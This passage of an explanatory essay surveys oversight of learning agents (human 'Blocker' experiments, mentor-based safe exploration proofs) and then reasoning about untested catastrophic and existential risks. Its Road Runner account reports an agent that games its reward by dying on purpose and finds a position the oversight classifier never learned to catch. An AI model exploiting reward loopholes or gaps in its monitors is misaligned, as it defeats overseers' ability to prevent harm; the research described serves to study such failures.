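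Oversight worked less well in Road Runner. The agent could earn more points by dying at a particular moment on the first level and replaying it than by struggling through the second. An early Blocker prevented this until, after 16 million frames, the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker's training data contained nothing like that position, and the Blocker failed to intervene. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in their 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the average rate from 0.002 deaths per frame to 0.0001, or one every 10,000 frames. An agent that searches for reward over millions of frames will still tend to find any remaining gaps in the Blocker's coverage.

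Saunders and colleagues estimate the human labour with a short formula:

C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time the human needs for each observation, N is the number of attempted catastrophes the Blocker must see, and ρ is the number of observations per attempt. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 120 and 166, which makes about 4.4 hours. But once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, ρ rose to around 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from an agent that careful would have taken 110 days. The Blocker learns much faster from a clumsy agent, just as a failure predictor gets most of its examples from clumsy early versions of an agent. For a harder game, Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers estimated a year or more of human labour, because the agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room that has a ledge to fall from.

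A person could also prevent all three catastrophes at the last moment. By contrast, the mistake that loses a point in Pong may come hundreds of frames before the point is lost, so a human who steps in when the ball is about to pass the paddle is too late. Blocking such mistakes takes skill at the task as well as quick reactions.

According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), robot systems that learn with a human in the loop generally rely on the operator to watch the robot, decide when to intervene and supply the correction. The paper's own system gives those jobs to a second learning agent and keeps the human as a backup.

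### Why trying everything ends in destruction

If watching an agent takes so much labour, one might hope to build an agent that explores carefully enough to need no help. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that one common goal for such agents rules this out. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every world that a computer could simulate,

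V* − V → 0

as time goes on, with probability 1. V is the reward that the agent can expect from its present position, and V* is the most that any policy could expect from there. Both run from 0 to 1, where 1 means the highest reward for ever.

This goal is modest, because past mistakes don't count against the agent. But Cohen and colleagues show that an agent that meets it has to try everything. Suppose a red button is always within reach, and the agent presses it nine times and then never again. Imagine a second world that is identical to the real one until the tenth press and gives the highest reward for ever after it. The agent never presses a tenth time, so its experience and behaviour are the same in both worlds. In the second world V* is always 1, because one more press would lead to the highest reward for ever. The agent's V stays below 1, provided that the real world offers no route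 to near-perfect reward for ever, which Cohen and colleagues call the "No Heaven" assumption. The gap between V* and V therefore never closes in the second world, so the agent is not asymptotically optimal. The same argument applies to any other finite number of presses, so an asymptotically optimal agent must press the button infinitely often.

If each press has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n presses is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this bound is 37% after 1,000 presses and about one in 20,000 after 10,000. An agent can avoid destruction only if it permanently loses access to the means of destroying itself, which Cohen and colleagues count as incapacitation. They compare such an agent to a patient in a mental hospital who is not allowed a pen.

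Cohen and colleagues accept the objection that no sensible agent would care about a magical tenth press, and they give an example of an agent that stops exploring. It can take a safe action with a reward of 0.5, or a risky one that gives nothing now but may some day start giving 1. At first the risky action is worth a try. If it fails at step 100, the chance that it will ever give a reward has fallen to 1 in 103, and another try is worth at most 0.46. The agent goes back to the safe action and may miss the higher reward, but it survives. Similarly, one of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but never tried it. The theorem is therefore an argument against demanding success in every conceivable world. An agent has to rule some worlds out, and the evidence for doing so must come from somewhere other than its own experiments.

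Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that leaves all its exploring to a mentor. It hands over control more often when it expects to learn a lot from the mentor's choices. They prove that in the long run Mentee earns at least as much reward as the mentor and almost never hands over control. The proof concerns an ideal agent that weighs every computable world at once, which no real program can do. In a simple simulated world with traps, an approximation of this agent did better than both its mentor and the older agents.

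### Delegating one door

At the two doors, a single question to the right person is enough. Kosoy's agent can take an action itself or delegate the choice to an advisor, who acts on its behalf while it observes. The advisor must meet two conditions:

- it never takes an action that leads into a trap
- in every state it has a probability greater than ε of taking an action that is best in the long run.

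The agent starts with a list of N hypotheses, each describing a possible world and how the advisor would behave in it. Before acting, it checks the action against every hypothesis still on the list and delegates to the advisor if, under any of them, the advisor would never take that action. In front of the doors, the advisor would never open the left one in world A or the right one in world B, so the agent delegates. The advisor opens the right door, which it would never do in world B, so the agent deletes world B from its list and reaches the good room without guessing.

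Kosoy proves bounds that depend on how far ahead the agent plans. If it cares about roughly the next H steps, its regret grows no faster than H^(3/4) and the number of delegations grows roughly as H^(1/4). The regret bound also contains a factor of N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses. Without that factor, an agent with H = 10,000 could lose up to a tenth of the possible reward and would ask about ten times. With 100 hypotheses the factor is 1,000, and H would have to exceed a trillion steps before the bound guaranteed anything. A real agent might do far better than its guarantee. The proof also assumes a finite list of hypotheses that includes the true world, whereas the world outside a laboratory seldom presents exactly the same state twice.

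### Staying near what the mentor has shown

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, do without the list. They write μₜ for the chance that the agent gets through step t without a catastrophe, so its chance of getting through all T steps is the product

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

An agent with a 99.9% chance of surviving each step has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. Doing well on average is therefore not enough, and the agent's total extra risk, compared with the mentor's, has to go to zero as T grows. The agent never sees μ, only what the mentor does when asked.

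Their first result is that, in general, an agent that asks about a shrinking share of its steps is almost certain to meet a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. Suppose each situation is a point on a line from 0 to 1, there are two actions, and the line is divided into 10,000 sections, with a coin toss deciding which action is safe in each. An agent that asks 100 questions in a million steps learns the safe action in at most 1% of the sections and guesses in the rest. In their construction, a wrong guess adds an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but the agent makes about 495,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of survival is about four in a million.

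The coin tosses make this case hopeless, since no rule connects one section with another. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the mentor follows a rule from a family that a program could learn if mistakes did no harm, such as "brake when the gap is below a certain length". They also assume what they call local generalization. If π(s) is the mentor's action in situation s, then

|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L × distance(s, s′)

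In words, what the mentor did in a similar situation is nearly as safe here, and L limits how quickly that stops being true. In the 2025 version, Plaut and colleagues have the agent do the following at every step:

1. Predict the mentor's action from the answers so far.
2. Find the most similar earlier situation in which the agent asked for help and the mentor took that action.
3. If it is further away than a set distance ε, ask, and do what the mentor does.
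4. Otherwise act on the prediction, and ask now and then anyway to keep the predictions accurate.

The proof that this works is short in outline. Suppose the agent predicts wrongly in situation s and does not ask. Then there is an earlier situation s′ within ε of s where the mentor did take the predicted action, and by local generalization the mistake adds at most Lε to the risk. If the agent makes M such mistakes, the total extra risk is at most

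L × ε × M

A smaller ε makes each mistake less dangerous but makes the agent ask more questions. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, Plaut and colleagues set ε to T^(−1/(n+1)). M then grows roughly as T^(1/(2n+2)), and the product Mε shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)). The share of steps on which the agent asks shrinks at about the same rate.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the extra risk and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question are both about 1% for n = 1 and 100 million steps. For n = 10 and the same number of steps, they are about 43%, and reaching 1% would take 10⁴⁴ steps. A camera image takes thousands of numbers to describe, so n would be in the thousands. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with a set of recordings would greatly reduce the number of questions.

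The 2024 paper dealt only with staying alive, and ended by asking whether an agent could also earn a high reward in a world with traps and no second attempt. The 2025 paper proves that it can. The proof splits the regret in two:

regret = (mentor's reward − what the mentor would earn in the agent's states) + (what the mentor would earn in the agent's states − agent's reward)

The first bracket measures how much worse the agent's states are than the mentor's, and the second measures how much worse the agent acts than the mentor would in the states the agent reaches. Once the agent has opened the wrong door, the second bracket is zero, because the mentor would earn nothing there either. The whole loss is in the first bracket, which the forgiving definitions of regret leave out. Plaut and colleagues show that if the total extra risk is at most R, the two brackets sum to at most (T + 1)R. Since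 R shrinks as T grows, the regret per step goes to zero.

### An unsafe mentor, or a slow one

In both Plaut papers, the guarantee compares the agent with the mentor. If the mentor has a 30% chance of a fatal error over the whole period, an agent with almost no regret has about the same chance. The 2024 paper suggests that if no nearly safe mentor exists for a task, it may be better not to automate it. Kosoy's agent, unlike Plaut's, can outdo a mediocre advisor, but only if the advisor never enters a trap, a condition human experts do not meet. If the advisor makes a mistake, the agent may treat the mistake as safe, as Seo and colleagues' method can.

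The mathematics also leaves out the time a mentor takes to answer. A car moving at 20 metres a second covers 40 metres in the two seconds its driver needs to look up and take the wheel, so it would have to recognise an unfamiliar situation at least that far ahead, plus its braking distance. Teachers are also not always available. The 2025 paper suggests that an agent might learn cautiously without a mentor from experiences that are bad but not fatal, and gives the example of someone who becomes more careful about food after a serious poisoning. Similarly, experiencing a mild shock seems to prepare a mouse to learn from a cage mate's shock.

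Above all, the agent must detect when it needs help. Plaut and colleagues assume that it can measure exactly how far a situation is from earlier ones. This is as hard as building a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has done. In their example, a spot 3.1 mm wide on an X-ray is far more dangerous than one of 3 mm, so the agent would have to treat the two as very different even though they look nearly the same. The Road Runner Blocker failed at an easier version of this problem. It had seen nothing like an agent waiting at the top of the screen, and it should have called the human back.

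### A mentor who does not know the danger

Blocking fails if the human does not recognise the danger, but handing control to a mentor can still work. Cohen and colleagues expect that in a complicated world there are some very dangerous sequences of actions that a mentor would not recognise as dangerous but will never carry out, because they are intricate and unfamiliar. For example, a chemist may never have mixed two particular solvents and may not know that the mixture explodes. An agent that copies the chemist will not mix them either, but an agent that tries out its own mixtures while the chemist watches might.

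The agent is protected only while it keeps to what the mentor does. Kosoy's agent takes an action on its own only if the advisor might have taken it, so it would never mix the solvents. Mentee follows its own best estimate whenever it is not exploring, so it might mix them if it expected a high enough reward.

The theory assumes that the mentor has an action for every situation, so the mentor cannot answer "I don't know" and may have to guess when asked about something new. The agent stores the guess like any other answer and applies it to everything within ε. One wrong answer can therefore mislead it many times.

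Copying gives no protection when the danger lies in something the mentor does routinely. Builders handled asbestos for decades before they knew that it caused cancer. An agent that learned the trade from them would have handled it too, without asking, because the situation was familiar. It would have done as well as its teachers, so its regret relative to them would have been zero.

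## Catastrophes that nobody has yet suffered

People learned that asbestos was dangerous because some of the builders who handled it fell ill while others lived to find out why. All other learning from others also requires someone to be harmed, or at least to expect harm, while someone else observes. Simeulue's warning came from people who had survived the 1907 tsunami. A disaster that has never happened has no victims to learn from, and if it kills everyone, nobody will be left to learn from it.

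In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) applied this objection to dangers that could wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. He argued that trial and error cannot work here, because "there is no opportunity to learn from errors". He also doubted that people would fear these dangers enough. He thought attitudes to risk come from long experience of dangerous animals, poisonous food, epidemics and wars, which killed many people but always left survivors who could learn from them. Evolution may have prepared monkeys to fear snakes, but human extinction has never happened, so neither evolution nor culture could have shaped our fears in response to it.

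Bostrom concedes that other species die out all the time, and people can learn something from them. The crater that an asteroid or comet left 65 million years ago, when the dinosaurs died out, is evidence of what an impact of that size can do. But most of the dangers on his list would come from new technology, and the fossil record contains no evidence about those.

### What 80 quiet years can show

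The world has gone about 80 years without a nuclear war. Suppose that the chance of a catastrophe is the same in every year, p, and that one year does not affect the next. The chance of n quiet years in a row is then

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound on p, the annual probability of the catastrophe, is the value at which n years without one would occur only 5% of the time. For large n, this bound is about 3/n, so with n = 80 it is nearly 4%.

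| Chance of catastrophe per year | Chance of 80 quiet years | Chance of a catastrophe in the next 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 8% |
| 1% | 45% | 55% |
| 2% | 20% | 80% |
| 3.7% | 5% | 95% |

Eighty years without a catastrophe are only about twice as likely at a risk of 0.1% a year as at 1%, so such a record is weak evidence about which risk is the true one. Over the next 80 years, though, a catastrophe would be unlikely at the lower risk and more likely than not at the higher one. For a technology that has existed for five years without a catastrophe, the 95% upper bound on the risk is 45% a year, which is too high to be informative.

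Some years are also probably more dangerous than others. Bostrom reports that President Kennedy is said to have once put the chance of a nuclear war with the Soviet Union "somewhere between one out of three and even". At those odds peace was at least as likely as war, so the absence of war does not show that Kennedy was wrong.

A longer record is much more informative. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) based their estimate on the at least 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed. They concluded that the chance of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below one in 14,000 a year and probably below one in 87,000. A species would have less than a one in a million chance of lasting 200,000 years at the first rate, and about a one in ten chance at the second. They add that these limits don't cover dangers our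 ancestors never faced, such as nuclear or biological warfare.

### The disasters that leave no witnesses

A clean record may also be misleading, because nobody would be left to find evidence of a catastrophe that killed everyone. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that people who estimate risks from the past will therefore underestimate the worst ones. They call the part of history hidden from observers in this way the anthropic shadow.

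Their simplest model has one possible disaster, such as a gigantic volcanic eruption, with probability P. If it happens, humanity survives with probability Q. Bayes's rule gives the probability that the eruption happened, given that people exist to ask:

PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)

If the chance of an eruption is P = 0.5 and the chance that observers survive it is Q = 0.1, then among 1,000 planets like Earth, eruptions strike 500 and leave observers on 50. The other 500 planets also have observers, so only 50 of the 550 planets with observers, or one in 11, have an eruption in their past. The true chance was one in two, 5.5 times as high. This ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero, so Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history supports no confidence in probability estimates for events that would certainly kill everyone.

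They think that impact craters may show the effect, because no known crater is both very large and recent. This is weak evidence, since rare events tend to be old anyway. If a huge impact happens once in 100 million years, there is only a 1% chance that one happened in the last million years, whether or not it would have killed the observers.

Physicists met the same problem when they asked whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth. In 1983 Hut and Rees argued that the risk was negligible, because cosmic rays have been striking the Earth and the Moon for about 4.5 billion years with more energy than any collider could reach in the near future. Ćirković and colleagues object that observers always find themselves on a planet that has survived, however common the disaster is elsewhere. Tegmark and Bostrom tried to avoid this problem by looking at when planets form. If such disasters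 were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. They estimated the rate at less than one per billion years.

### Survival as evidence

The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that the shadow is essentially irrelevant to estimating risks. In his view, people should base their beliefs on the evidence they have, and it does not matter in itself that they could not easily have had different evidence. Survival is evidence that deadly events are rare.

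Suppose Jack knows that life on Earth has only a one in ten chance of surviving an eruption, but does not know how often eruptions happen. They might happen in half of all periods or in one period out of 11. He looks back over 11 periods and finds one eruption, which life survived.

| What Jack learns | Probability if the rate is one in two | Probability if the rate is one in 11 | Which rate it favours |
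|---|---|---|---|
| Life survived all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | One in 11, by 281 to 1 |
| There was exactly one eruption, given survival | 39% | 9.9% | One in two, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Both facts together | 0.054% | 3.9% | One in 11, by 72 to 1 |

The shadow appears in the second row. Given that life survived, Jack should expect to see a single eruption if eruptions are common. But life would have been very unlikely to survive if eruptions had come in half of all periods, and that matters far more. Together the two facts favour the rate that Jack observed. He would get the same answer by counting eruptions, since life is equally likely to survive one eruption whatever the rate.

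Thomas also imagines Jill, who lives on Mars and studies the Earth. She would exist whatever happened on Earth, so no part of its history is hidden from her. Apart from knowing who they are, she and Jack can have the same evidence, and Thomas sees no reason for them to reach different conclusions.

Much of the appeal of the shadow comes from comparisons with ordinary selection effects. If Sarah fishes with a net that has six-inch holes, catching only big fish teaches her nothing about small ones. Thomas replies that the size of the holes normally doesn't depend on what is in the pond. If somebody had designed the net to catch every fish there, the big holes would be evidence that the pond had no small fish. Jack's survival is more like the designed net, because it depends on the rate he wants to know.

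Rose (2024) started a discussion of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Lukas Finnveden found a case in which a small anthropic shadow still appears. The case requires more than one inhabited planet and a disputed rule, under which people reason as if they had been picked at random from all observers. His observer initially thinks the risk per period is equally likely to be 50% or 10%, then survives one period. Ordinary reasoning lowers the probability of the higher risk to 36%, while the disputed rule lowers it to 38.5%. Finnveden doubts that any significant shadow is real.

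Thomas has the stronger argument, and if he is right, the Earth's long survival is evidence that colliders are safe after all. His reply doesn't help when the record is short, though, because Jack becomes confident only by looking back over many periods, and nobody can do that for a technology invented a few years ago.

### Lucky escapes

A near miss could teach people about a danger without hurting anyone. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, define a near miss as an event in which chance helped to avert failure, and argue that organisations find it harder to learn from near misses than from obvious failures. They think managers judge a near miss a success and so feel safer, whatever the calculated risk.

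In one experiment, participants saw data on past failures, and one group also read about a near miss. Lucky escapes like this often made people bolder, even though someone who already knows the odds should learn little from one. A driver who knows that the brakes fail on one trip in six is no safer on the next trip just because they worked on the last one.

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, asked why some near misses lead to complacency and others to action, using hurricanes and an oil rig in the path of a storm as examples. In the abstract, which Schneier (2015) quotes in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, they attribute the difference to how people interpret the event. People who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the next danger and take more risks.

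Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, the same near miss can raise or lower a person's expectation of disaster, depending on how they interpret it. Suppose two rig managers go through the same storm, each with an expectation of disaster of V = 0.30 and a learning rate of 0.3. If the first counts the near miss as a harmless storm, λ is 0 and V falls to 0.21. If the second counts it as most of a disaster, with λ at 0.8, V rises to 0.45. The first manager is in much the same position as a monkey that has watched a calm companion beside a snake.

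Near misses also add little to an estimate of the risk. Suppose that over 80 years a tanker has broken loose near a refinery eight times, or about once a decade, and drifted past each time. Eight escapes are compatible with a 31% chance of a collision each time, which allows a disaster rate of about 3% a year. That is only slightly below the bound of nearly 4% from 80 years without a collision. A much better estimate requires working out from the tides and the shape of the harbour how often a loose tanker would hit the refinery. If the answer is one time in ten, the risk is 1% a year. The harbour master can still learn from the escapes what to fix, and stronger moorings would help whatever the exact figure.

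### Smaller failures and other people's rockets

An organisation can also learn from failures that do real but limited damage. Rocket launches are good for studying this because their failures are public and expensive, but the industry survives them. Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, found that organisations that launch rockets into orbit learned more effectively from failures than from successes, and that knowledge gained from failures faded more slowly.

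Surprise is one likely reason. If an organisation expects 5% of its launches to fail, a failure produces a prediction error of 0.95 and a success an error of only 0.05. Failures also prompt investigations that routine successes do not. After the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, killing its crew of seven, a commission went through 30,000 documents and conducted more than 200 interviews, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*.

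University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) reports that organisations which fail spectacularly often do better in the long run. This may partly be survivorship bias, since organisations destroyed by a failure have no chance to improve. In Morgan's *Learning From Failed Attempts*, Madsen himself advises learning from smaller and cheaper mistakes.

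One organisation's failure can change what others do, at least for a while. The Space Review describes how a wiring fault destroyed a Delta rocket in 1986. Special teams then inspected the wiring of existing boosters across the industry and generally found much to criticise. Engineers tested how insulation wears and developed new procedures and tools to protect the wires before launch. Twelve years later, the same type of simple fault destroyed another rocket. Lessons from failure may fade more slowly than lessons from success, but they still fade. To illustrate with invented rates, an industry that loses 5% of what it has learned each year keeps 54% after 12 years, while one that loses 15% a year keeps 14%.

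Milder versions of an event can help people estimate the risk of one that would kill everyone. Bostrom's example is small meteors, which help scientists estimate the chance of a large impact. If impacts become 100 times rarer with each tenfold increase in diameter, and a 100-metre object strikes every 10,000 years, a 10-kilometre one should strike about every 100 million years. This method works only if the pattern holds for objects larger than any whose impacts have been observed, and Ćirković and colleagues warn that the rate of impacts may also have varied over time.

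People can sometimes learn of a possible catastrophe from harm to another species. Bostrom describes Australian researchers who were trying to develop a contraceptive to control mice and accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed all the unvaccinated mice it infected and half the vaccinated ones. Without anyone being infected, people could suspect that a similar change would make human smallpox deadlier. The researchers published their work, which also worried Bostrom, because a report of an accident can inform people who want to cause similar harm deliberately.

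### Warnings worked out in advance

When there is no victim, no near miss and no smaller version, people can only reason about what would happen. Before the first atomic bomb test, there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicists could not settle the question by experiment without taking the risk, and they could not learn from anyone else's experience because nobody had set off such a bomb before. We now know that the bomb could not have ignited the atmosphere. Bostrom still calls the test the first man-made existential risk, because people have to act on what they know at the time.

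Such reasoning is most reliable when scientists can check its parts separately. To estimate the danger from asteroids, they can count the objects whose orbits pass near the Earth instead of relying on craters, and Ćirković and colleagues accept that such searches are now more important than the crater record. The count does not depend on whether anybody survived an earlier impact, so it avoids the dispute about the anthropic shadow.

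Suppose that a disaster with a new technology needs five things to go wrong in turn, and that experts' estimate of each probability could be off by a factor of three. If all five errors run in the same direction, the final estimate is off by a factor of 243. A false warning is also hard to correct because nobody can safely test it, which is also why Lindström and Olsson's volunteers never tried the other picture. Each year without a disaster is only slight evidence against the warning.

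It is uncertain whether people will act on warnings of a harm that nobody has yet suffered. The volunteers in Phelps's scanner responded to the threat of a shock they never received, but they already knew what pain was. Concern about colliders led physicists to publish safety reviews, including one in 2008 for the Large Hadron Collider. Writing them took up some physicists' time, but nobody had to give up an experiment, so the reviews are weak evidence that people would make a real sacrifice.

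Nuclear weapons are a harder test, with a discouraging result. Bostrom points out that people predicted the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, and it happened anyway. The mathematician John von Neumann, one of the main architects of early American nuclear strategy, reportedly said it was "absolutely certain" that there would be a nuclear war and that everyone would die in it. If he did say this, he understood and feared the danger but did not keep away from it.

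Part of the explanation may be that a country that pays to prevent a worldwide disaster also protects countries that pay nothing, whereas a villager on Simeulue who runs uphill saves his own life whatever his neighbours do. Bostrom notes that markets tend to undersupply this kind of shared protection. A government can therefore fully believe the warning and still leave other countries to pay.
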